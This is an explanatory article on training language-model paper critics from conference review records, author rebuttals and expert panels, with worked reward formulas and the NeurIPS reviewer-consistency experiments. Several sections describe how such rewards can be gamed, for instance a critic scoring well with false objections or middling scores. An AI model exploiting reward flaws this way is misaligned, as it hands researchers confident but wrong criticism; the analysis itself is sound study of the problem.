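# Peer review records and expert panels as reward signals for AI research critics

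## What is an AI research critic, and why train one on reviewers' judgments?

An AI research critic is a language model trained to find flaws in research papers. It takes the text of a paper and returns a list of objections, sometimes with an overall score. Many papers about these systems use the name "AI reviewer". The "AI" refers to the critic, not the research, which can come from any field.

Interest in critics has grown with the number of papers that need reviewing. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021, more than five times its 2014 total (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). AAAI, another AI conference, ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities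 of AI reviewers*).

An invented example shows what goes in and what comes out. Suppose a paper claims that a reading app raises primary-school pupils' test scores. Four schools took part, with 30 pupils in each. Two head teachers volunteered their schools to use the app for a term, and the other two schools taught as usual. Scores rose by eight points in the app schools and by three in the others, a difference that the authors report as statistically significant. A critic might return this:

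1. The schools that used the app had volunteered for it. Keener teachers could explain the larger gain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the app.
2. The analysis treats 120 pupils as 120 independent observations. The app went to whole schools, so the study really compares four units, and the reported significance is much too strong.
3. The paper does not name the reading test that the pupils took.

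Overall score: 4 out of 10.

Suppose also that item 3 is wrong because the paper names the test in an appendix. Each numbered item is a *criticism*, one self-contained objection to one aspect of the paper. The score and the decision to accept or reject are *verdicts*, judgments on the paper as a whole. Kim and colleagues call a criticism a "review item", and Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) call it a "review point" in *PaperCritic*.

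### Why a program cannot mark the answers

Developers improve many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is the *reward signal*, the number that training is meant to raise. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often calculate the score unaided, by comparing an answer with the known result or running tests on a code patch. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, reserves "verifiable" for rewards that a program decides, without a human or a second neural network that the model could fool.

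Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that slow checking becomes fast once people have done the hard work of preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases. For other tasks, proposing a solution is much easier than checking it. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Wei names five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check tracks quality closely, and scores can rank solutions.

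Criticisms of research do poorly on most of that list, though some do worse than others. Item 3 in the reading-app review is easy to check, since anyone can open the appendix. For item 2, a statistician with the data could rerun the analysis with schools as the units, but would still have to judge how much of the paper still holds. Item 1 is harder still. A new trial that assigned schools at random could show whether the app works, but even a positive result would not refute the objection that *this* study could not have shown it.

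Checking is also slow. The 45 scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms, about nine and a half minutes each. No one can write a complete answer key in advance, either. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes this difficulty for open-ended tasks in general, where several quite different outputs may be valid and each may meet only some of the requirements. Ryu and colleagues concede that no collection of human or machine reviews lists every valid concern about a paper, so a criticism that matches nothing in the collection may still be right.

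Developers therefore use human judgment in place of the missing check. They reward the critic for agreeing with people who have read the paper, assuming those people are right often enough for the critic to learn from them.

### How training uses a judgment

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or fragment of a word, given the text so far. It writes by repeatedly choosing the next one according to those probabilities. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make some continuations more likely and others less likely.

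*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example texts. For a critic, the examples are papers paired with reviews that people wrote or edited, and training makes such a review a likely continuation of such a paper. The model learns the format, the tone and the usual complaints, but also the reviewers' mistakes. If human reviewers often overlook appendices, the model learns to make criticisms like item 3 along with the good ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that good examples are expensive, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

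A *reward model* makes use of such comparisons. It is a model that developers train to predict a human judgment, so that it can score outputs no human has read. In the standard design, annotators see two outputs, A and B, for the same input and pick the better one. The reward model gives each output a number, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and training fits those numbers to the annotators' choices through the formula

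$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean that annotators are equally likely to prefer A or the alternative, and a one-point lead for A means that they should prefer it about 73% of the time. A developer can also train a reward model on direct grades, such as a mark for whether a criticism is correct. In either case, the critic trains against predictions of human opinion and may learn to exploit errors in them.

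*GRPO*, short for group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of outputs for one input (64 per question in that work), and a reward model or a rule scores each. The procedure then compares every score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

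Training makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, with a penalty for moving the model far from a reference version of itself. If four reviews of the reading-app paper score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their $A_i$ values are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. In the simplest version, every word of an output has the same value, so training reinforces a false criticism in the best review as much as the true ones around it.

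An AI research critic is unrelated to the "critic" in older reinforcement learning methods, which is a helper network that estimates how much reward to expect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that GRPO does without this network.

### What a conference stores about a paper

OpenReview, a web platform where conferences run peer review, has the largest supply of human judgments on machine learning papers. A *review record* is everything a venue stores there about one submission: the reviews, the scores, the author response, the discussion and the decision. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2021, describe that year's procedure in detail.

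Authors submitted anonymised papers by 28 May. Reviewers then filled in a form for each assigned paper, with a summary, a main review covering originality, quality, clarity and significance, a comment on limitations and societal impact, and the number of hours spent. They also gave a rating and a confidence score. The rating ran from 1 ("trivial or wrong") to 10 (a seminal paper, in the top 5% of those accepted), with the acceptance threshold between 5 and 6. Several points on that scale are defined by where the paper would rank among accepted papers, not by how many errors it contains. The confidence score ran from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (the reviewer knew the related work well and had checked the mathematics and other details carefully).

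On 3 August the authors saw their reviews, at least three for nearly every paper, and had a week to respond. The reviewers began their discussion on 10 August and could continue exchanges with the authors. Reviewers could change their ratings during this process, so a record may contain both an initial and a final score. An area chair, the person responsible for a batch of papers, then wrote a meta-review explaining how the reviews, the response and the discussion led to a recommendation to reject the paper or accept it as a poster, a spotlight or an oral presentation. Area chairs could mark on the form that a recommendation might move up or down. Senior area chairs helped make decisions consistent across area chairs, and authors learned the outcome on 28 September.

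Almost every part of such a record can become a training target:

| Part of the record | What a developer can take from it |
|---|---|
| Review text | Example reviews for supervised fine-tuning, or a reference list of criticisms for the critic to match |
| Rating | A number for the critic to predict |
| Confidence | A weight for that reviewer's rating |
| Author response | A hint as to which criticisms the authors accepted or disputed |
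| Meta-review | A hint as to which criticisms influenced the area chair |
| Decision | An accept-or-reject label to predict |

Review records need some care before they are used for training. NeurIPS published the 2021 reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only where the authors opted in, so a developer who collected them would see mostly accepted papers. Ryu and colleagues used ICLR submissions instead, and sampled accepted and rejected ones in proportion. Authors also revise their manuscripts, so *ProReviewer* (2026), which describes a critic trained on ICLR 2025 submissions, pairs each review with the version that the reviewer read. Otherwise, the training examples would include complaints about flaws that the authors had already fixed. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) keeps each paper together with its reviews and author responses, using data from NeurIPS, ICLR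 and ICML.

Choosing a training target also defines what counts as a good review, often without discussion. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* that developers and benchmark designers usually treat acceptance decisions, meta-reviews and area chairs' remarks as the truth about a paper or a review. A critic trained to predict acceptance learns what committees accept, but it may not learn to tell a sound objection from an unsound one.

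### Expert panels

The other source of human judgment is an *expert panel*, a group of specialists whom researchers recruit to grade papers or criticisms under a fixed protocol, outside the normal review process. Conferences produce review records anyway when they choose their programmes, whereas a panel costs extra money and covers far fewer papers, but researchers can decide exactly what to ask it.

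Kim and colleagues had scientists grade individual criticisms written by human reviewers and AI systems. The team chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, all with public peer reviews and public pre-review manuscripts, and matched each paper to a scientist from its subfield. The scientists first marked whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance on three levels, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Under this protocol, a scientist would mark item 3 in the reading-app review as incorrect and would not rate its significance.

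The panel was meant to evaluate AI reviewers, but grades like these could also train a reward model. Ryu and colleagues use experts more sparingly. They interviewed seven AI researchers about what makes a criticism good and decided that it must have correct premises and raise at least a moderate concern that a main claim of the paper, or the central evidence for it, may not hold. Three experts then graded 226 criticisms on scales based on these two conditions. Ryu and colleagues had a language model grade the full set of about 23,000 on the same scales and checked its grades against the experts'.

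### Agreement on what, and errors of which kind

Rewards based on verdicts teach a critic different things from rewards based on criticisms. Two reviewers might both give the reading-app paper a 4 for unrelated reasons, one because the schools volunteered and the other because she finds reading apps uninteresting. Two others might both raise the volunteering problem but score the paper 3 and 6, because they differ on how much a flawed study of an important question is worth. A critic rewarded for predicting the score can therefore earn the full reward even if the objections it lists are false. Grading each criticism prevents this, but it requires the specialist's nine and a half minutes.

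People can also be wrong in two ways, whichever kind of judgment they give. We can write a reviewer's score as $q + b + e$, where $q$ is the score the paper deserves, $b$ is a *shared bias*, an error that most experts in the field make about the paper, and $e$ is the reviewer's own deviation, from mood, haste or taste. (It is doubtful that a deserved score exists for something like interest, but more plausible for the correctness of a single criticism.) Averaging the scores of several independent reviewers shrinks $e$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. If $e$ is typically 2 points for one reviewer, it is about 1 point for the average of four and half a point for the average of sixteen.

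Suppose that reading researchers have all learned to analyse pupils one by one, and that nine out of ten panellists therefore mark item 2 as incorrect. Item 2 is then a *dissenting objection*, a criticism that most experts in the field would reject at the time. This one is right, though many dissenting objections are not. Adding ninety panellists with the same training would give much the same result, and their close agreement would look like reliable grading. Under GRPO, random grading errors would make item 2 more likely in some groups of reviews and less likely in others, so over many papers they would largely cancel. A shared error would make it less likely nearly every time, until the critic rarely raised it.

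## How are critics trained on conference review records?

Developers usually begin by training a model to copy human reviews, and many then use reinforcement learning. Published systems differ mostly in where the reward comes from. Some developers calculate it from the reviewers' scores or the text of their reviews, and others use the authors' replies to the reviews.

### Copying human reviews

In 2018, Kang, Ammar and colleagues released PeerRead, an early public dataset of manuscripts with their reviews and accept-or-reject decisions. Researchers could use it to train models to imitate the reviews or predict the decisions. In *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) count it among the foundations for later work on generating reviews.

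OpenReviewer (Idahl and Ahmadi, 2025) is a model with eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads a full paper and writes a review, and its developers fine-tuned it on expert reviews. CycleReviewer (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reviews research papers that another model in the same system drafts. Its developers also used supervised fine-tuning, on a dataset called Review-5K.

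Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025) added a long written analysis to the reviews and ratings that the model learns to copy. In each example in their DeepReview dataset, this analysis comes before the review and rating and includes a check of the paper's novelty against earlier work. The resulting critic, DeepReviewer, learns to write such an analysis before giving its verdict. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* reports that the training set contains about 13,000 ICLR papers.

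When reviewers disagree about a paper, imitation training doesn't account for which review is better founded. If one reviewer gave the reading-app paper a 3 and another gave it an 8, fine-tuning on both reviews makes the critic more likely to produce either one.

It does bring a critic's scores much closer to human ones. Zeng and colleagues tested several critics on 472 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They measured the squared distance between each predicted score and the average human score, and how well the critic's ranking of the papers matched the human ranking (1 would be a perfect match):

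| Critic | Training on reviews | Mean squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 12.0 | 0.16 |
| CycleReviewer | Copying | 4.4 | 0.48 |
| DeepReviewer | Copying | 3.4 | 0.54 |
| ReviewRL before reinforcement learning | Copying | 2.8 | 0.34 |
| ReviewRL | Copying, then reinforcement learning | 2.6 | 0.63 |

A squared error of 12.0 corresponds to a typical miss of about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale, and one of 2.6 to a miss of about 1.6. Most of that improvement came from imitating example reviews. General-purpose models tend to overrate papers, as Zeng and colleagues point out, and training on real scores corrects this quickly. A model that keeps its scores near the middle can have a low error and still rank papers poorly. This may be why, before reinforcement learning, ReviewRL had a lower error than DeepReviewer but ranked the papers considerably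 worse.

### Rewarding agreement with the reviewers' verdict

For the reinforcement learning stage, Zeng and colleagues drew on 17,877 papers, nearly all from ICLR (2017–2024) and NeurIPS (2021–2022). Their reward has a part for the score, a part for the format and a part for the overall quality of the text. The score part is

$$R_{\text{rating}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{s}-\bar{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

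where $\hat{s}$ is the critic's score, $\bar{s}$ is the average of the human scores, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the reward falls as the two move apart. An exact match earns 1, a miss of $\sigma$ points earns 0.61, and a miss of $2\sigma$ earns 0.14.

The format part, $R_{\text{format}}$, subtracts one for every required component that the output lacks, such as the block of reasoning before the review. Zeng and colleagues add the two parts with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and cut off the result so that it stays between 0 and 1:

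$$R_{\text{rule}} = \text{clip}(\alpha R_{\text{rating}} + \beta R_{\text{format}},\ 0,\ 1)$$

For the remaining part, a second language model acts as a judge. It compares the critic's review with a reference review of the same paper on factual accuracy, completeness, detail, comparison with related work, constructiveness and clarity. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if the judge prefers the critic's review and 0 if it prefers the reference. The final reward is

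$$R = \gamma R_{\text{rule}} + (1-\gamma) R_{\text{judge}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

With these weights, a review that beats the reference earns at least half of the maximum, however far its score is from the human average. For some papers, the reference is a language model's summary of several human reviews, and for others it is a meta-review from the DeepReview dataset.

The critic's claims were graded as more correct only when the reward included the judge. Zeng and colleagues also trained a version on score and format alone, and had another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, grade the reviews from 1 to 5. Correctness was graded 4.18 after fine-tuning, 4.17 after further training on score and format, and 4.52 after training on the full reward. The gain is encouraging, but one language model supplied the reward and another graded the result, so it may partly reflect biases that the two models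 share.

Most papers have an average score between 5 and 6, so a critic can earn a good reward by giving every paper the same middling score. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning stage, the model rated nearly everything at about 6. They therefore rebalanced the data by removing some of the papers with average ratings of 5–6 and repeating those with higher or lower ones. Rebalancing alone helped only partly, but combined with fine-tuning it produced scores across the whole scale.

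ReviewRL's test set also has an unusual mix of papers, with 472 chosen so that their average ratings spread about evenly over the scale. Very good and very bad papers are easier to rank than middling ones, so the correlation of 0.63 probably overstates how well ReviewRL would rank an ordinary batch of submissions.

A developer must also decide which human scores to use, since reviewers can change theirs after the authors respond. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) uses scores saved before and after that stage at ICLR 2024 and 2025. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025, and nearly all the changes were increases. OpenReview displays only the final scores, so anyone who collects the records later may pair a reviewer's initial review with a score given after the authors' response. *ProReviewer* avoids this mismatch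 by using initial scores, and InternReviewer by using no scores.

ProReviewer differs from ReviewRL mainly in how the critic reads. It goes through a manuscript section by section and keeps a log of the paper's claims, its own open questions and its notes. At each step it decides what to read next, and it can mark a claim from the introduction as weak once it has seen the experiments. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log. The reward has four parts:

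- a penalty for invalid steps, such as citing a log entry that does not exist or finishing before it has read all the main sections;
- a check that the review has a summary, a strength, a weakness and a score;
- a language model's grades for technical depth and for how firmly the criticisms rest on the paper's content;
- a reward for matching the average human score, $\max(0,\ 1-|\hat{s}-\bar{s}|/9)$ on a scale from 1 to 10.

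ProReviewer's developers used 4,011 ICLR 2025 submissions for training and validation and 1,000 ICLR 2026 submissions for testing. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on examples from a much larger one, then applied GRPO. ProReviewer scored 0.57 out of 1 on an average of four grades for review quality and one for score agreement. A reimplementation of ReviewRL with the same base model, training stages and reward functions scored 0.49, so most of the gain probably comes from how the critic investigates the paper.

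ProReviewer's developers also tested critics on papers into which researchers had inserted logical errors, so the correct answers did not depend on reviewers' opinions. ProReviewer reported 27% of these errors in its final reviews, compared with 21% for the best alternative. This is progress on a critic's main task, but nearly three-quarters of the errors still went unreported.

### Rewarding what a review talks about

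*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) bases its reward on the topics a review covers, not on reviewers' scores. A classifier labels each sentence for eight aspects, including criticism, praise, examples, methods and suggestions, and the reward for an aspect rises when more of the review's sentences address it. A ninth component, METEOR, a metric from machine translation research, measures how much wording the review shares with the manuscript.

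REMOR-U was trained with equal weights on all nine reward components. For REMOR-H, the weights were estimated from people's votes between pairs of reviews, using a variant of the preference formula in the previous section. Every weight had to be positive, because an unrestricted fit had made some of them negative. Out of a total weight of 9, the estimate put 8.67 on wording shared with the paper, 0.16 on suggestions and 0.11 on importance and relevance. Each of the others, including criticism, received the minimum of 0.01. Votes on whole reviews are probably weak evidence of which parts earned them, since it is hard to believe that readers value a review almost entirely for repeating the paper's vocabulary.

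Both models earned more than twice the average reward of human reviews. However, the models were trained to increase this same reward, so the comparison shows that the optimisation worked, not that the reviews were better. The classifier counts criticisms whether or not they are true.

*REM-CTX*, later work by the same researchers (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026), also gives the critic descriptions of the figures in the paper under review and an assessment of the paper's novelty, both written by other language models. The training reward combines the REMOR components with a new component for each of these two additions. Each new component is the share of relevant sentences in the review that agree with the supplied text, or zero if no sentence is relevant. On a dataset of 234 papers from computer science, biology and the physical sciences, the new critic had the highest total on the nine REMOR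 components, which were again part of its training reward.

More important for a critic, the measure of criticism tended to fall during training when agreement with the novelty assessments rose. This side effect is to be expected when the reward is for agreement. If the supplied assessment calls an idea new, a critic that points out an older paper with the same idea gets a lower reward.

InternReviewer's reward is based on the text of human reviews instead of their scores. The human review serves as the gold standard, and a model called POLAR-7B measures how closely the critic's review resembles it in meaning. For a similarity score $s$, the reward is $2\tanh(s/10)$, which rises with $s$ but levels off at 2. The critic can also search the literature, and it loses reward if it cites a paper it did not retrieve. This penalty is a factual check, but it covers only whether the critic found the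 paper it cites, not whether its objection is sound.

### One paper, two reviews, two rewards

An example shows what a score reward and a similarity reward have in common. Suppose three reviewers rate the reading-app paper 3, 6 and 8 on the ICLR 2024 and 2025 scale (1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10), for an average of 5.67. The reviewer who gave a 6 missed the appendix and wrote, "The paper does not name the reading test." The developer uses that review as the reference.

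The critic then writes two reviews of the paper:

- Review A gives a 6 and objects, "The authors do not name the reading test."
- Review B gives a 3 and objects, "The analysis should treat schools, not pupils, as the units."

As before, the objection in A is false and the one in B is true. A simple similarity reward is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Review A shares six words with the reference ("the" twice, "not", "name", "reading" and "test"), and both texts have eight words, so it scores 12/16. Review B has ten words and shares only three ("the" twice and "not"), so it scores 6/18.

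| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the objection true? | No | Yes |
| Distance from the average human score | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Score reward, ProReviewer's formula | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Score reward, ReviewRL's formula with $\sigma = 1$ | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Similarity reward, word overlap | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The false review gets the higher reward in every case. ProReviewer's formula gives a much milder score penalty, but if these two reviews form the whole group and the score is the only reward, GRPO gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1 under either formula.

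Neither reward calculation includes a check of the objection against the paper. The score reward depends only on the critic's score and the average human score, and the similarity reward depends only on the two texts being compared. If the authors had forgotten to name the test, Review A would be true, but only the first row of the table would change. The same holds if they had analysed the data by school, which would make Review B false.

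The similarity reward also depends on which human review the developer happens to pick. If the reviewer who gave a 3 had raised the problem with the units, and the developer had used that review as the reference, B would have won. Word overlap can also mislead, as InternReviewer's developers point out, because a text can share most of its words with the reference and say the opposite. "The paper does name the reading test" scores 0.93 here, more than Review A. InternReviewer's developers chose POLAR-7B because it is meant to compare meanings, and a good comparison of meanings would catch the contradiction. It would still rank A above B, because A makes the same point as the reviewer.

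Such rewards can still be useful. If reviewers make more true objections than false ones, a critic that resembles them will also learn more true objections than false ones over thousands of papers. ReviewRL's judge is also supposed to consider factual accuracy, but it returns one preference for the whole review, so a detailed, clear review can still win even if it contains a false objection.

### Learning from the authors' replies

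Authors usually answer reviewers' objections one at a time. If a reviewer complains that the paper does not name the reading test, but the appendix does, the authors will point this out. These replies therefore label each criticism at no extra cost, and the labels come from people who know the whole paper well.

Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *GOODPOINT*, built a training method on this idea using about 19,000 ICLR papers. They had GPT-4.1 split the reviews into separate criticisms, match each one with the authors' reply, and label whether the authors agreed that the criticism was valid and what they said they would do about it. A criticism counts as successful if the authors agreed with it and either promised a revision or left the issue for future work.

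They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on successful criticisms only. Next they applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model. Some pairs consisted of a review with more valid criticisms and one with fewer. In others, the worse version was a good criticism that a language model had deliberately spoiled, for example by making it vague or inserting a false claim about the paper. The pairs with false claims come closer to training on truth than any of the score-based methods, because the worse version is known to contain an error.

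To evaluate the result, Mun and colleagues had a language model check the quality of each criticism, then used another model trained to predict how authors would reply. By this measure, the share of successful criticisms rose from 8.0% to 14.7%. GPT-5.2, with no special training, reached 45.8%. Thirteen researchers also judged criticisms of their own papers. They accepted 58% of the trained model's criticisms as valid, compared with 42% for the model it started from and 72% for Gemini 3 Flash. With only about 60 criticisms per model, the difference between 58% and 42% was not statistically significant, but the researchers rated the trained model's criticisms as significantly more specific and more helpful.

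The study with the 13 researchers is also useful because nobody was deciding whether to accept their papers. They had no reviewer to please, though they may still have been protective of their work.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RBTACT*, rank replies instead of sorting them into successes and failures. From 4,825 ICLR 2024 papers they matched 75,542 criticisms with replies, and had GPT-5 place each reply in one of five classes. From best to worst, the authors:

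1. made a concrete revision;
2. gave a specific plan for one;
3. made a vague promise;
4. defended the paper without changing it;
5. deflected the point.

Wu and colleagues then formed 21,822 pairs of criticisms with different outcomes and trained a model on them with DPO. Both criticisms in a pair concern the same paper and the same topic, such as experiments or writing, so a request to fix a typo is never paired with an objection to the experiments.

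The trained model writes one criticism on a requested topic. Three experienced reviewers graded its output for 50 papers on a scale of 1 to 5. It averaged 3.46 for actionability, meaning how readily authors could act on the criticism, compared with 3.38 for GPT-5-chat and 3.28 for the same model before DPO. GPT-5-chat scored higher on overall helpfulness, 4.47 to 4.26. The differences are small, but the trained model has only eight billion parameters, and it scored highest on the quality that Wu and colleagues set out to improve.

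*ACTREVIEW* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses authors' replies to rewrite the training examples. A reviewer may say only that the statistics look wrong, while the authors' reply shows what a remedy would involve. GPT-5.4 read both, then diagnosed the problem and suggested fixes, writing as if it were the original reviewer. The critic never saw the reply. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on most of the roughly 40,000 examples and used the rest for GRPO. For each of the GRPO examples, GPT-5.4 wrote a marking scheme, with some requirements that a good answer must meet and others that earn partial credit. The critic's mark under this scheme was its reward.

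Two annotators with reviewing experience then compared the critic with other systems on 200 examples. They preferred its suggestions to GPT-5.1's in 57% of cases, counting a tie as half a win. On technical accuracy, the critic was about level with GPT-5.1, winning 51% of comparisons for suggestions and 50% for diagnoses. In a separate check of 175 examples from newer papers, 28% of the critic's outputs contained a technical error and about 6% contained a severe one. These rates were no higher than those of the other systems. Training on replies seems to have made the criticisms more useful for revision but not clearly more correct.

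### What an author's agreement is worth

The obvious objection to all three methods is that authors want their papers accepted, so they may concede a bad point to please a reviewer or resist a good one because admitting it would get the paper rejected. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives of the response period can shape replies, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that replies can include "strategic promises".

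Kargaran and colleagues found that at ICLR 2025, 56% of papers whose average score rose after the author response were accepted, compared with 8% of those whose score stayed the same. The first group had started with higher scores, so the increase does not explain the whole gap, but authors still have an incentive to win reviewers over. Replies with clarifications backed by evidence were more likely than vague ones to precede an increase, which gives authors a reason to contest a false criticism properly rather than give in to it.

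Resistance to correct criticisms is harder to measure, since somebody other than the authors would have to decide which criticisms were correct. The reading-app paper shows what it does to the labels. The replies below are invented:

| Authors' reply | Was the criticism right? | GoodPoint | RbtAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are right. We have redone the analysis with schools as the units." | Yes | Success | Best class |
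| "We agree, and will mention in the final version that the schools volunteered." | Yes | Success | Second class |
| "Analysing pupils individually is standard in our field." | Yes | Failure | Fourth class |
| "Appendix B names the test." | No | Failure | Fourth class |

The last two replies get the same label, although the authors are wrong in one case and right in the other. In RbtAct's training data, more than three quarters of the pairs rank a criticism that led to a revision, or a promise to revise, above one that the authors defended against or deflected. Some of the lower-ranked criticisms were surely mistaken, and the critic should learn to avoid them. Others may have been correct but unwelcome, and training discourages those too.

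Authors also tend to share their field's biases. If they and their reviewers habitually analyse pupils individually, training a critic on the authors' replies gives it no more incentive to raise the problem with that unit of analysis than training it on reviewers' scores does.

A reward for revisions may also favour requests that authors can meet quickly. Within a response period, authors can add a comparison or rewrite a paragraph, but they cannot run a new trial with randomly assigned schools. GoodPoint's results hint at this bias. After fine-tuning on successful criticisms, the model made more points that human reviewers had not raised, but the increase was mostly in requests for experiments on more datasets. After DPO, the gains covered a wider range, including the soundness of the theory. Wu and colleagues report that RbtAct's improvement did not come only from minor issues, so the bias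 need not dominate.

Ma and colleagues include only weaknesses that authors could resolve in a reply. Their benchmark therefore leaves out the hardest cases, such as fundamental disputes about novelty, deep conceptual disagreements and flaws that no revision can repair. The objection that the schools using the app had volunteered is probably one of these, since the authors can admit the problem but cannot remove it from the study they ran. For such criticisms, having experts audit the labels, as Mun and colleagues suggest, looks more promising than trying to read the replies better.

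## How often do human reviewers agree with each other?

Every part of a review record that a developer might train on comes from the few people who happened to review that paper. Other reviewers might have given it a different score, raised different objections and reached the opposite decision. NeurIPS has twice measured how often the decision would change, by sending the same submissions to two separate committees.

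### The two NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They randomly selected about 170 of the 1,678 submissions for two groups to judge independently. They assigned reviewers to the groups at random but split the area chairs by hand so that both groups covered the same range of expertise. Authors responded to each group separately. Before the results came in, Cortes guessed that the groups would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median guess in a public forecast was about 30%.

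Four papers dropped out. Of the other 166, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on 43, or 25.9%, although the main text of the retrospective gives 25.0%. The forecasters had therefore been about right. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, so each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, which still surprised many researchers.

The "half" is approximate because it rests on so few accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the first one's choices. The area chairs also knew which papers were duplicates and may have treated them a little more leniently.

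In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10% of a much larger pool of submissions. They split the reviewers anew for each paper, and this time they did not tell the committees which papers had a duplicate. When the first reviews went out to authors, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
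| Committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other did not accept | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Share of one committee's rejections that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 580 papers include 118 that the authors withdrew after reading their reviews. The results changed little as the conference grew, although many researchers believed that reviewing had become more arbitrary.

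If a developer uses decisions as labels, a different committee would change about half of the "accept" labels but only about one in seven of the "reject" labels. Similar numbers of papers would move in each direction, because a selective conference rejects many more papers than it accepts.

### Agreement beyond chance

A split rate of 23% sounds lower than it is. Two committees that drew lots would also agree on most papers, because each would reject most of them. *Kappa* allows for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

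$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

It is 0 for committees that draw lots and 1 for committees that always agree. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average. Two lotteries with that acceptance rate would split on $2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 = 35.1\%$ of papers, so

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{0.230}{0.351} \approx 0.35$$

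Beygelzimer and colleagues report the same quantity as a 35% improvement over the random baseline. For 2014, lotteries that accepted 43 and 44 papers out of 166 would split on 38.7% of them, which gives a kappa of $1 - 0.259/0.387$, or about 0.33. (Beygelzimer and colleagues put the 2014 improvement at 31% because they round the acceptance rate to 25%.)

The 2021 figure depends partly on how withdrawn papers are counted. Authors withdrew both copies at once, so the calculation treats these papers as agreements to reject, although neither committee had reached a decision. Beygelzimer and colleagues had a good reason to include them, since authors are more likely to withdraw after bad reviews. Without the withdrawn papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of the remaining 764, or 26.6%, and kappa falls to 0.31.

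In 2021, when one committee rejected a paper, the other also rejected it about 85% of the time, but they agreed on only 49% of the papers that one committee accepted. If both had chosen papers at random at the same acceptance rate, these figures would have been about 77% and 23%. In both cases, agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect, so the counts in the table do not by themselves show that the committees were better at recognising bad papers than good ones.

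A similar pattern appears in grant reviewing. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% for the best ones. Yet their scores differed more for the poorer applications. Two reviewers can disagree over whether an application is fair or deficient and still agree that it shouldn't be funded.

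In 2021, NeurIPS committees barely agreed on which papers to highlight. One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for an oral presentation or a spotlight, and the other picked 25. Only three papers were on both lists, a kappa of about 0.08. Organisers choose these papers partly for their interest to a broad audience, so the choice may depend more on taste than an ordinary acceptance does. If a developer used oral presentations as examples of outstanding papers, the critic would learn mostly one committee's preferences.

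Making the conference less selective would have improved agreement very little. If the committees had accepted every rejected paper that an area chair had marked as suitable to move up, the acceptance rate would have risen to 34.4%, but kappa would have stayed at about 0.35.

### What the committees disagreed about

When the two committees disagreed about a paper, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed each committee's area chair and senior area chair what the other committee had written. They asked whether the disagreement was real and, if so, which committee had been right. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers, but from both committees for only 18.

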